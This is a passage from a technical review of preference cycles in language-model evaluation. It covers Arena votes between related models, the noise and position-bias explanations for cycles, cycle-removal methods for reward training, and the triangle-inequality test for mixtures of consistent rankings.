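Xing's model gives every pair its own multiplier, so it does not predict which pairs should break the rule. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, make such a prediction from an older idea in choice theory, that people who compare two nearly identical options look only at the few details in which they differ. The better option then wins more often than it would if the two were less alike but their scores were unchanged.

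Votes between answers with similar style and content should be more lopsided than their scores imply, which corresponds to a multiplier above one on the score gap. This is because a voter's impression of each answer contains some error, and when the answers are similar, the errors are similar too and largely cancel in the comparison. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* already allowed for this by dividing each pair's score gap by a spread for that pair, but it estimates the spreads from the votes alone and does not connect them to how the models are related.

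Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of models into four groups before looking at any votes: versions of one model, different sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted one multiplier for each kind of related pair and fixed the multiplier for unrelated pairs at one. The data were 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs, including 17 pairs of versions, 49 pairs of sizes and 119 other pairs from the same lab.

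| Relation between the models | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Direct-against-indirect slope, 2023–24 | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, other generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 1 by definition | | 0.99 | 1 by definition |

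A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. In one of the largest cases, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%.

The slopes come from a check that does not fit scores to the whole table. For each pair with at least three opponents in common, the team compared the log-odds in the pair's own votes with the log-odds implied by the pair's votes against those opponents. The two estimates use separate votes, and under Bradley–Terry they should be equal on average, which gives a slope of 1. Unrelated pairs have a slope of 0.99, so the rule describes them well on average. The steeper slopes for related pairs agree with the multipliers.

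#### A triple that breaks only the stronger conditions

Suppose A and B are versions of one model with scores of 0.5 and 0, and C is an unrelated model with a score of −0.1. The multiplier of 1.37 applies only to A against B, giving log-odds of 0.685 instead of 0.5. The choice probabilities are then:

- P(A over B) = 66.5%
- P(B over C) = 52.5%
- P(A over C) = 64.6%

The majorities support the order A, B, C, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because A beats the weaker C less often than it beats B. The score-difference rule also fails, because the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.685 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.185 instead of zero. Moderate stochastic transitivity holds, since A beats C 64.6% of the time, which is more than the 52.5% for B over C.

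The strong condition fails only if the unrelated model's score is close to that of one of the two versions. Here C must be less than 0.185 below B, which is 37% of the gap between A and B. If C were further below, A would beat C more often than it beats B, and only the score-difference rule would fail. An unrelated model slightly above A would also break the strong condition. For Llama 3 70B and 8B, if unrelated pairs follow the rule, any unrelated model less than about 33 Elo points above the larger model or below the smaller one would form a triple with them that breaks the strong condition.

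Confirming one of these triples takes many votes. In the example, an observed difference between 66.5% and 64.6% would need about 3,300 votes on each of the two pairs to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. An observed loop sum of 0.185 would need about 1,000 votes on each of the three pairs. The tests by Xing and by Bakshi and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling many pairs, but they test the score-difference rule, not strong stochastic transitivity. Gharat and colleagues list triples from 2023 votes as breaking the strong condition but give no vote counts for them. The simulation test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* covers language models' own choices, not human votes.

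#### Ties, timing and the 2025 votes

Related models tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, against 35% for unrelated pairs. Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties in their main analysis, so its multipliers describe only the votes in which people picked a winner. Keeping ties as a separate outcome gave multipliers of 1.21 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.13 for the same lab. Counting ties as half wins gave 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The direction of the effect is stable, but its size for versions depends heavily on how ties are treated.

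Timing seems unlikely to explain the effect. Arena often shows a new model against its predecessor soon after launch, when voters and opponents may differ from those in other weeks, but giving each model a separate score for every week barely changed the multipliers. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

Votes also vary more than independent coin flips would. For the 2023–24 data, a standard measure of this variation was 1.71, compared with an expected value of 1 for coin flips. Bakshi and colleagues reduced their test statistic accordingly, from 177.6 to 104, which is still far beyond chance. Xing's simulations generate independent votes and don't correct for the extra variation, so any other source of variation between pairs, such as a change in the prompts people sent, would count as part of the circular excess.

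The 2025 release, with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, is consistent with the earlier result but could not have established it alone. Its multipliers are all above one, and together they improve on Bradley–Terry (p = 0.004, or 0.008 after allowing for the extra variation), but each is uncertain. With the same minimum of 50 votes per pair, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37, and those for sizes and for the same lab start at about 1.0.

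#### What makes related models different

Bakshi and colleagues replaced the family groups with measures of how similar the two models' answers were. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted more decisive votes, with a multiplier of 1.12 for each standard deviation, and adding the family groups then improved the fit very little. In a 2024 release, similarity of formatting was the best single predictor, and the family groups still added information. Both results suggest that surface similarity matters more than similarity of meaning. These correlations don't show that similarity causes more decisive votes, because models from the same family also write alike and may attract similar prompts.

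Pooling over prompts could be part of the explanation. Related models might be strong on the same prompts and weak on the same prompts, while an unrelated opponent has a different pattern. The team grouped prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers rose slightly instead of disappearing, but prompts within a topic still differ.

An experiment with four AI judges suggests that differences between prompts matter. The judges chose among three answers, and the researchers tested whether adding a near-copy of one answer would take votes mainly from the original. Pooled over prompts, the log-odds of the unrelated answer against the original rose by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within individual prompts, they rose by only 0.03, and the interval included zero.

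### Effects on rankings and predictions

Correcting for family relations barely changes the leaderboard. On the 2023–24 votes, the corrected scores have a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the uncorrected ones, the largest change is 8 Elo points, and no two versions or sizes of a model swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores.

The predicted results between related models change more. On held-out votes, plain scores put the log-odds for these pairs about 9% too close to zero. A developer comparing a new version with the old one would therefore do better to collect votes between the two. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes estimate the win rate to within about three percentage points. With votes against other opponents, bias alone causes an error of about 2.5 points, however many votes the developer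 collects.

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether a correction improves predictions for votes the model has not seen. Their correction adds a decisiveness multiplier and a tie multiplier for each of the three kinds of relation, six parameters in all. On a random fifth of the 2023–24 votes, it reduced the prediction error by 0.00096 nats per vote, or about 0.1% of the total error of about 1.05 nats. Almost all of the improvement came from predicting ties better.

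More flexible models gained at most 0.0002 nats per vote overall, and all predicted worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models missing from the training votes. One was a rank-2 version of the General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues, which gives each language model four extra numbers and can represent cycles. Others gave pairs their own spreads or multipliers, learned from votes alone.

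The correction may not carry over to new models. The team took the multipliers learned from the 2023–24 votes and, without changing them, predicted winners between related models in the 2025 release. The gain was 0.14 thousandths of a nat per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, too uncertain to show an improvement.

### Other human data

Three other datasets allow partial checks. In PRISM, people's ratings of related models' answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.50 for versions, 0.27 for sizes and 0.33 for other models from one lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. This fits the idea that impressions of similar answers share errors. When Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the winner against each of the others, they got multipliers of 1.30, 1.18 and 1.15, but all three intervals include 1.

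MultiPref has randomized pairings, so Arena's way of choosing pairs cannot explain a result there. But it contains only six models and only one pair that differs in size. The multiplier for that pair was 1.47 (interval 0.83 to 2.37). It was 1.81 among crowdworkers and 1.14 among experts. For the two other same-lab pairs, the multiplier was 1.11 (interval 0.93 to 1.31).

The summarize-from-feedback data are more relevant to reward models, because they contain many comparisons of two summaries that the same model wrote for the same post. Developers often train reward models on such pairs, which are as closely related as two answers can be. If votes on these pairs were more decisive than votes on answers from different models, a single Bradley–Terry formula would give the wrong score gap for at least one kind of pair.

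Bakshi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 posts. They gave each summary its own quality, so that a language model would not appear more decisive just because its summaries vary widely. The multiplier for two summaries from the same language model was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), relative to comparisons between a human-written summary and a machine-written one.

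They rightly consider the result inconclusive. The multiplier was 1.02 in the training split alone and 1.08 in the validation splits, and both intervals include 1. The combined figure is higher than either, which suggests that it depends on how the model links the two sets of data. Among pairs of machine-written summaries, greater similarity went with less decisive choices, the opposite of the Arena result. When the team simulated choices with known multipliers, the errors in recovering those multipliers were about half the size of the estimated effect.

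### Where the two explanations conflict

Xing's attention-based explanation implies that voters are less decisive about pairs that are hard to tell apart, because they miss the differences. Bakshi and colleagues found that voters are more decisive about near-copies, and they present this as evidence against Xing's explanation.

The conflict is less direct than it looks because Xing did not test which pairs receive more attention. The equation allows any positive multiplier, so near-copies could have a high one if their few differences are easy to spot. The top triples in Xing's data may also show the same pattern as the larger dataset, since they include GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-1106-preview, which Bakshi and colleagues classify as from the same lab. Xing attaches no significance to this. Attention would then explain both results, but only because it can fit almost any pattern. Xing's account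 would be testable only if someone measured how hard each pair is to compare before looking at the votes.

The treatment of ties explains part of the disagreement between the two papers. A voter who cannot see a difference between two near-copies may call a tie, and both main analyses drop ties, so they keep only the votes of people who noticed a difference. The higher tie rate between related models fits this explanation. It does not explain the whole disagreement, because the multiplier for versions is still 1.19 when ties count as half wins.

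The two explanations also predict failures of strong stochastic transitivity in different triples of models. If voters miss a real difference between the best and worst models in a triple, the best beats the worst too rarely, whether or not any of the three are related. If near-copies cause the failures, the triples should contain two related models and a third that is slightly better or worse than both.

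## Cycles produced by noise, near-ties and answer order

The simplest explanation for recorded cycles is that the chooser has one consistent ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. Even a chooser who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly produces some cycles by chance, and produces more when the answers are close in quality. The results for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge fit this explanation, since its cycles were most common among models of similar strength and were rare after averaging over several calls.

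How much noise can explain depends on how noisy the chooser is. Researchers can measure this by asking the same question twice.

### How often people repeat a choice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this kind with people. The participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same language model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%).

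If a person picks the better answer with probability p each time, two independent verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement implies that p is 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who prefers A to B and B to C 80% of the time prefers A to C 94% of the time, and produces a cycle on 7.5% of such triples. The table repeats the calculation for pairs that participants had first called "much" or "slightly" better.

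| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Implied choice probability | Cycles if both adjacent preferences have this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% | 5% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% | 15% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% | 7.5% |

The first two rows fit the idea that noise is greatest for close answers, although the groups are so small that the gap between them could easily be due to chance. With 75 pairs overall, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which would put the cycle rate between about 3% and 16%. Verdicts from the same person may also be related, which would make the uncertainty larger.

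The 7.5% is also based on the assumption that 68% is the agreement rate for the two adjacent pairs in a triple. If it is the average for all three pairs, the better answer in each adjacent pair would win about 74% of the time, A would beat C 89% of the time, and the cycle rate would be 12%. The rate can be similar when some pairs are noisier than others. Suppose 76% of answers are good and 24% are poor, and people always prefer a good answer to a poor one but otherwise choose at random. They would again agree with themselves 68% of the time, and 11.5% of triples would be circular.

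All 75 first verdicts in the study favored one answer, but the second time participants could say that the answers were about the same, which counted as a failure to repeat the verdict. This makes people look less consistent than they would be in a forced choice. However, the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, so people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

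The calculated 7.5% is higher than every AI-judge rate that can be expressed as a share of triples (0.25% to 5.7%) and the 4% limit for crowdworkers judging search results. Noise as large as that found in people would therefore be more than enough to produce the published rates.

Even if noise could produce cycles at the published rates, that does not show that it did. Many published rates come from averaged verdicts or from answers of very different quality, both of which reduce cycles. An AI judge's errors may also differ from a person's. At temperature zero, a judge that makes an arbitrary mistake on a pair will usually make the same mistake again, so its verdicts can be repeatable and still contain errors. A low rate could also include a few triples on which the judge's preferences really are circular.

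### Near-ties

Defenders of the noise account point out that cycles are more common among answers of similar quality, but circular preferences would produce the same pattern. A judge who weighs accuracy, clarity and completeness has no reason to form a circular preference when one answer is clearly best on all three. Circular preferences are plausible only when each answer has some advantage over another, and such answers will often be similar in overall quality.

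*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reduces the influence of near-ties by defining a cycle rate that counts a triple only if its preferences exceed a set margin, and that gives less weight to cycles whose weakest pair is near 50/50. This helps only if the choice probabilities are accurate. When each pair has only one verdict, every preference is recorded as 100%, even if the pair is a near-tie.

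Letting the judge declare a tie can also reduce cycles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested this with Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on prompts with four answers each. Two of their sets of instructions listed the same criteria, but one told the judge to find a winner wherever possible and the other told it to declare a tie whenever in doubt. The second set cut the share of prompts with a cycle from 5.7% to 2.3%, but it also lowered the judge's accuracy, measured as agreement with the human-preferred answer, from 82.0% to 76.8%.

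The fall in cycles suggests that many of them involved verdicts the judge was unsure of, but random ties would also reduce cycles, since a circular triple needs three decisive verdicts. If a quarter of all verdicts became ties at random, the number of circular triples would fall by 58%, about the same as the drop observed. To show that close pairs cause the cycles, the researchers would have to check whether the new ties fell on the pairs that had formed cycles.

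### Removing cycles to improve rankings

A more practical argument for the noise account is that removing cycles improves rankings and training. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PGED, a method that does this. It adds up the votes of several AI judges on every pair of answers, then discards verdicts until no cycle remains, keeping as many votes as it can.

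In one test, Hu's team used AI judges to rank 30 models on AlpacaEval and measured the correlation with the benchmark's own ranking, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Removing cycles raised the score of each of three small judges:

| Judge | With cycles | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 44.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.7 | 57.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| All three combined | | 62.7 |

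Removing cycles thus added between 1.6 and 3.2 points for a single judge, and combining the judges added at least 4.8 more. In another test, the team used its method to choose training answers for two language models. Llama-2-7B scored 67.2 on a reward model's scale after training on those answers, against 66.1 after training on randomly chosen answers and 66.7 after training on the longest ones. The team did not run this test without the removal step, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from removing cycles.

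Hu and colleagues take the consistent gains as a sign that most cycles come from noise, but the ranking would also improve if the cycles reflected the judge's real preferences. The reference ranking cannot contain a cycle, so circular verdicts must contradict it somewhere. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and C to A 55% of the time. Discarding the preference for C over A gives the best single ranking, A, B, C, even though that preference was not a mistake.

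Some of the team's other tests use mathematics and programming problems, where correct answers rank above incorrect ones by definition. Cycles there are errors, so removing them should help. This is weak evidence about questions where people reasonably weigh different qualities against each other.

The team also proves that, with enough judges, the method recovers the true preferences with high probability. The proof assumes that the true preferences contain no cycle and that each judge reverses any given preference less than half the time. It therefore assumes that observed cycles come from noise, and cannot be evidence that they do.

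### Treating cycles as measurement error in training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues state the noise assumption explicitly and build a training method on it, Topological Consensus Rewards. During training, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and an AI judge compares all the pairs. The method uses a fast procedure to approximate the order that agrees with the most verdicts, then discards the verdicts that contradict the order it finds. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

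The paper also proposes the cycle incidence rate, the share of prompts with at least one cycle among their answers. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the rate with four answers per prompt was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would give 62.5%. Assuming no ties, between 1.3% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, similar to the rates for older judges on other data.

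#### What the simulations show

The argument for discarding verdicts is that wrong verdicts tend to belong to more cycles than correct ones. If the judge mistakenly puts the worst of ten answers above the best, that verdict can form a cycle with each of the eight answers between them. A correct verdict is in a cycle only if some other verdict is wrong.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues test this with simulated judges. Each simulation has 8 to 12 answers with a true ranking, so every cycle must come from an error. Every verdict has the same chance of being correct, between 70% and 90%. On average, 85.2% of the verdicts that the method discarded were errors, compared with 20.1% of all verdicts. The result shows that the method can find errors when they are the only cause of cycles, but not that real judges' cycles come only from errors.

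The simulations also use much higher random error rates than the measured cycle rates suggest. If every verdict had the same chance of being wrong and there were no ties, a cycle rate of 5.0% to 8.2% among four answers would mean that only 1.7% to 2.9% of verdicts were random errors. Even the lowest error rate in the simulations, 10%, would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts.

The judge's accuracy supports the same conclusion. With the instructions used for most of the training, Qwen3-32B disagreed with the human choice in 14.3% of non-tied comparisons, but only 6.7% of prompts had a cycle. Random errors at that rate would have produced cycles in about a third of prompts. Most of its disagreements with people must therefore have been consistent with one another or have involved answers next to each other in its ranking, where reversing a verdict creates no cycle.

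With only four answers, a cycle often gives no clue to which verdict was wrong. If exactly one triple is circular, the fourth answer either beats all three of the others or loses to all three, so its comparisons don't help identify the error, and any of the three verdicts in the cycle could equally be the wrong one. Under the paper's noise model, this happens in two-thirds of the cases where a single wrong verdict creates a cycle. Discarding one of the three verdicts then ranks the three answers arbitrarily, whereas using their win rates would have given them equal rewards.

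#### What the training results show

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with several reward methods, each five times, and had GPT-4.1 judge the results on Arena-Hard. Their method averaged 52.9, against 51.6 for rewards based on each answer's share of wins. The difference of 1.3 is about twice its standard error. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, trained with a different algorithm, the two methods scored 52.5 and 51.9.

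Differences of about one point also appear between methods that should perform identically. One alternative discards no verdicts and uses the best-fitting scores from the Hodge decomposition as rewards. When the judge compares every pair without ties, these scores are proportional to each answer's wins minus losses. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers, so in that case Hodge scores and win rates produce the same rewards. Yet training with Hodge scores gave a result of 52.5, compared with 51.6 for win rates. The gap must come from the treatment of ties or from variation between training runs. The team's own method also got a different score, 51.8, in a second set of runs that appears to use the same setup as the first.

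The comparison with win rates is also limited because, on prompts without cycles, the new method discards nothing and gives the same rewards as win rates, ties aside. Any gain must come from the minority of prompts with cycles. These may be more common in training than on RewardBench 2, because in training one model writes all the answers, so they are likely to be close in quality.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried reversing a verdict in each cycle instead of discarding one. This scored 51.0, slightly less than using win rates did, and they conclude that cycles come from random uncertainty and not from firmly held but mistaken preferences. However, their algorithm chooses which verdict to reverse at random. In a cycle of three with one mistake, it would reverse the mistaken verdict only a third of the time, so reversal should perform poorly whatever caused the mistake. The difference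 in scores is also well within the variation between runs.

The paper acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if cycles come mainly from random error, and that the method may discard valid preferences otherwise. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which applied the Hodge decomposition to rankings, had already warned that cycles may be inherent in the data rather than due to error. It adds that even one person judging by several criteria can have cyclic preferences.

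### Relabelling inconsistent pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who built the Skywork collection of 40 million preference pairs, correct labels instead of removing cycles. They train a Bradley–Terry reward model and find the human-verified pairs that it gets wrong. They then search the unverified data for similar pairs and have a group of language models relabel them, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In the large-scale stage, the language models judge again only the pairs whose labels disagree with the reward model.

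The relabelling improves reward models, mostly because of the human input. In a test of one round, relabelling by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Adding the human examples raised it by a further 0.9, and filtering by people gave a gain of 2.3 over the starting model. The team also reversed the labels on many of the pairs it had discarded and added them to the training data, which raised the average score of its best model from 85.8 to 88.6.

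That increase suggests that the original labels on the reversed pairs were wrong more often than right, at least by the standard of the benchmarks, but it does not show that the errors were random. Many of the public labels came from language models, which may share a bias towards certain kinds of answers, and a consistent bias can also make most of the labels on a set of pairs wrong.

The method also defines inconsistency differently. It flags pairs whose labels disagree with a reward model, rather than triples whose labels disagree with one another. It will therefore flag at least one pair in every cycle, even if every label records a real preference.

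### Why removal also affects close comparisons

Removing cycles from a set of verdicts removes close comparisons more often than easy ones. If a Bradley–Terry judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, each with the same probability, removing every cycle would discard the triple eleven times as often when that probability is 60% as when it is 90%.

Close comparisons have the least reliable labels even when they are not part of a cycle. Removing them could improve a ranking or reward model simply because the remaining labels are more accurate. This could also explain the improvement Yu and colleagues found when they removed circular verdicts before fine-tuning a judge.

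Researchers could separate the two effects by removing, in a separate test, the same number of equally close comparisons that are not part of a cycle. If this gave the same improvement, the gain would come from removing unreliable labels in general. If removing the cycles worked better, cycles would help identify errors that closeness alone does not. None of the gains described above was tested this way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses the simplest method of removing close comparisons without looking for cycles. It keeps only the pairs in which people called one answer "much better", because the other labels proved too inconsistent.

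### Answer order

Position bias consistently pushes a judge toward whichever answer is in the preferred place, so it is neither random error nor a preference between the answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that consistent errors, such as always favoring longer answers, do not create cycles, so cycles point to random error. This is true for length, which ranks the answers, but position bias does not rank them and can create cycles.

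Suppose three answers are equally good and the judge picks the first one it sees 80% of the time. If the researcher shows A before B, B before C and C before A, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A 51% of the time, and produces the opposite cycle less than 1% of the time. If the researcher shows A before B, B before C and A before C, a cycle in either direction occurs 16% of the time.

A simple model separates the effect of the answers' scores from that of position bias. The log-odds of choosing A over B are s_A − s_B + b when A comes first and s_A − s_B − b when A comes second, where s_A and s_B are the scores and b is the strength of the position bias. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) describes a more general version, with separate terms for scores, position bias and circular preferences. The bias term drops out when the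 two orders have equal weight in the data.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders prevents this kind of bias from creating a majority cycle. In the simple model, the average for A over B is above one half exactly when A has the higher score, even if b differs from pair to pair. The averages can still break the score-difference rule. If A's score is one above B's, B's is one above C's, and b is 3, the averages are 55.1% for A over B, 55.1% for B over C and 63.1% for A over C, but under the rule the last would be 60.0%. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities removes the bias, because b cancels.

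Position bias can also make random error worse. When a judge strongly favors one position, averaging over both answer orders brings its preference probability close to one half, so a few sampled verdicts on a pair are almost as unreliable as coin flips. To measure the preference reliably, researchers need either the judge's exact probabilities, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, or many calls in each order.

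### Whether the same cycle returns

The most direct way to identify the cause of a cycle is to judge all three pairs again, in both answer orders, and see whether the cycle returns in the same direction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both directions are equally likely, so a cycle that appeared by chance is as likely to come back reversed as unchanged.

The table compares three causes of cycles, assuming that the first cycle ran in the direction its cause makes more likely. For noise, the judge prefers A to B and B to C 80% of the time each, and A to C 94% of the time. For position bias, the answers are equally good, the judge picks the one shown first 80% of the time, and each answer was shown first once. For circular preferences, the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A 80% of the time each, regardless of order.

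| Cause of the first cycle | Same cycle, same answer order | Reversed cycle, same answer order | Same cycle, all orders swapped | Reversed cycle, all orders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Position bias | 51.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| Circular preferences | 51.2% | 0.8% | 51.2% | 0.8% |

If researchers repeat each comparison only in its original answer order, they cannot distinguish position bias from circular preferences. Swapping the answers in every pair reverses a cycle caused by position bias but does not change one caused by circular preferences.

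The check does not require estimating any scores. Researchers can take all the triples that formed a cycle in the first round, judge them again, and count how many form a cycle in the same direction as before and how many in the opposite direction. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and position has no effect, the two counts should be equal on average, even if some triples are much more closely matched than others. Selecting triples because they were cyclic does not bias the result, as long as the second round uses new verdicts.

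The drawback is that few chance cycles recur in either direction. Among 1,000 triples with the noise described in the table, about 75 would form a cycle in the first round, and only about six of those would form one again in the second. With circular preferences as strong as those in the table, about 39 of the 75 would recur, nearly all in the same direction as before. Even a few recurrences can be informative. If the two directions were equally likely, five recurring cycles would all keep their original direction about 3% of the time.

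An imbalance between the two cycle directions is inconsistent with the score-difference rule, but not necessarily with weak stochastic transitivity. For a single triple of answers, Bradley–Terry allows a cycle in a given direction at most 12.5% of the time, strong and moderate stochastic transitivity allow up to 25%, and weak stochastic transitivity allows up to 50%. If a triple cycles in the same direction more than half the time, that is therefore evidence that the judge's majority choices form a cycle. Showing that a rate exceeds one of these limits takes many repeated judgments if the rate is close to the limit.

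The repeats also have to allow the chooser to answer differently. People need enough time between repeats to forget their earlier choices, as in the three-day study. An AI judge at temperature zero will tend to reproduce any cycle, so researchers should sample its answers at a higher temperature or reword the instructions without changing their meaning. If a cycle disappears when the wording changes, an arbitrary error explains it better than a preference between the answers does.

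Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for circular patterns that recur across samples, but leave this to future work. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on ten prompts even though its preferences did not depend on answer order. A small first test would be to repeat those comparisons many times to see whether any of them form a stable cycle.

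## Cycles produced by mixing consistent preferences

A majority cycle can persist no matter how many votes researchers collect, even if every voter has consistent preferences and makes no mistakes. The Condorcet paradox, introduced earlier, is the standard example. Ramon Llull noticed the effect in the thirteenth century while writing about church elections, and Condorcet formalized it in 1785.

Suppose three annotators compare answers A, B and C. The first judges only accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second judges only brevity and ranks them B, C, A. The third judges only tone and ranks them C, A, B. Their verdicts on the three pairs are:

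| Annotator's criterion | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | A |
| Brevity | B | B | C |
| Tone | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

The rows could represent three criteria instead of three people, with a single AI judge applying one criterion at random in each comparison. The judge would prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. The rows could also be types of prompt, as in the earlier example of three models that are good at coding, essays and arithmetic.

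If the judge instead checks all three criteria on every pair and picks the answer that is ahead on two of them, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Its preferences really are circular, even though it is consistent on each criterion.

### The limit on what consistent rankings can produce

The size of the majorities can separate these two judges. A cycle consists of three preferences: A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking can agree with at most two of them, since agreeing with all three would put A above itself. If each verdict comes from a ranking drawn at random, the three choice probabilities add up to the average number of these preferences that a drawn ranking agrees with. So

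P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The same limit applies to the cycle in the opposite direction, so the sum cannot be below 1. Psychologists call this limit the triangle inequality and usually write it as P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. The two forms are equivalent because P(C over A) equals 1 − P(A over C).

If the three majorities in a cycle are equal, each can be at most two thirds. Three majorities of 70% add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Majorities of 60% add up to 1.8 and are possible. To produce them, the judge would use one of the three rankings in the example, chosen at random, in 80% of comparisons. In the other 20%, it would use the reverse of one of them, also chosen at random.

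For up to five answers, some mixture of rankings fits the whole table of probabilities if and only if every triple satisfies the inequality, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. With six or more answers, the probabilities must also satisfy further inequalities.

The next table applies the rule to several sets of probabilities, including some from earlier examples.

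| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(C over A) | Sum | Majority cycle? | Could a mixture of rankings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 51% | 1.55 | yes | yes |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 2.00 | yes | yes, just |
| 90% | 60% | 55% | 2.05 | yes | no |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.10 | yes | no |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.50 | no | no |

The first row is the cycle among image generators in human votes. Even if more votes confirmed it, the cycle could come entirely from combining votes by people with different but consistent tastes, or votes on different prompts.

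The last row satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the sum test. A chooser who always follows some ranking, and always prefers A to B and B to C, must always prefer A to C. The Condorcet case in the second row passes the sum test but fails weak stochastic transitivity. Any triple that satisfies moderate or strong stochastic transitivity passes the sum test, because P(A over C) is then at least the smaller of the other two rates. Many triples that satisfy neither condition also pass.

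Showing that the three majorities in a cycle sum to more than 2 takes many more votes than confirming the cycle. If the observed majorities are all 70%, 17 votes per pair make each one significant at the 5% level, but it takes about 180 per pair to show that their sum is above 2.

The rule also gives a threshold for the recurrence check on recorded cycles. Three probabilities that add up to at most 2 have a product of at most (2/3)³, or 29.6%, so a judge that draws a new ranking for each comparison cannot produce a cycle in a given direction more often than that. A higher rate over many repeats would rule out this kind of mixture. A judge that draws one ranking and keeps it for all three comparisons never produces a cycle, so having each annotator judge all three pairs in one sitting would remove cycles that come only from differences between annotators.

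#### What can go wrong with the test

A sum below 2 does not prove that the chooser is consistent. A judge that follows a circular preference half the time and the reverse circle the other half chooses each answer in a pair 50% of the time, so the sum is 1.5, the same as for coin flips.

A sum above 2 proves circular preferences only if the same mixture of people, prompts and criteria applies to all three pairs. Suppose a leaderboard collected its votes on A against B from coding prompts, on B against C from essays, and on C against A from arithmetic. If A is better than B at coding, B better than C at essays and C better than A at arithmetic, each majority is 100% and the sum is 3, even though no voter has circular preferences. Real imbalances would be smaller, but Arena's votes on different pairs come from different periods and users, so a small excess over 2 would not prove circular preferences.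 The cycles constructed from UltraFeedback ratings also depend on changing the mixture, since the criterion differs from pair to pair.

### Testing the rule on people and language models

Psychologists have used the sum test to re-examine people's apparently circular choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober proposed it in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) as a replacement for weak stochastic transitivity when testing whether one person's preferences are transitive. Their 2011 paper, *Transitivity of preferences*, found that data from many studies designed to provoke intransitive choices fit a mixture of rankings.

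The test gives more mixed results when applied to each person separately. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people chose between gambles. They each judged every possible pair of five gambles 20 times. The original analysis had used a numerical index to classify 18 of the 30 as intransitive. Brown and colleagues compared a model in which a person's ranking varies but each choice follows one ranking exactly, with a model in which the person has a single ranking and occasionally makes errors.

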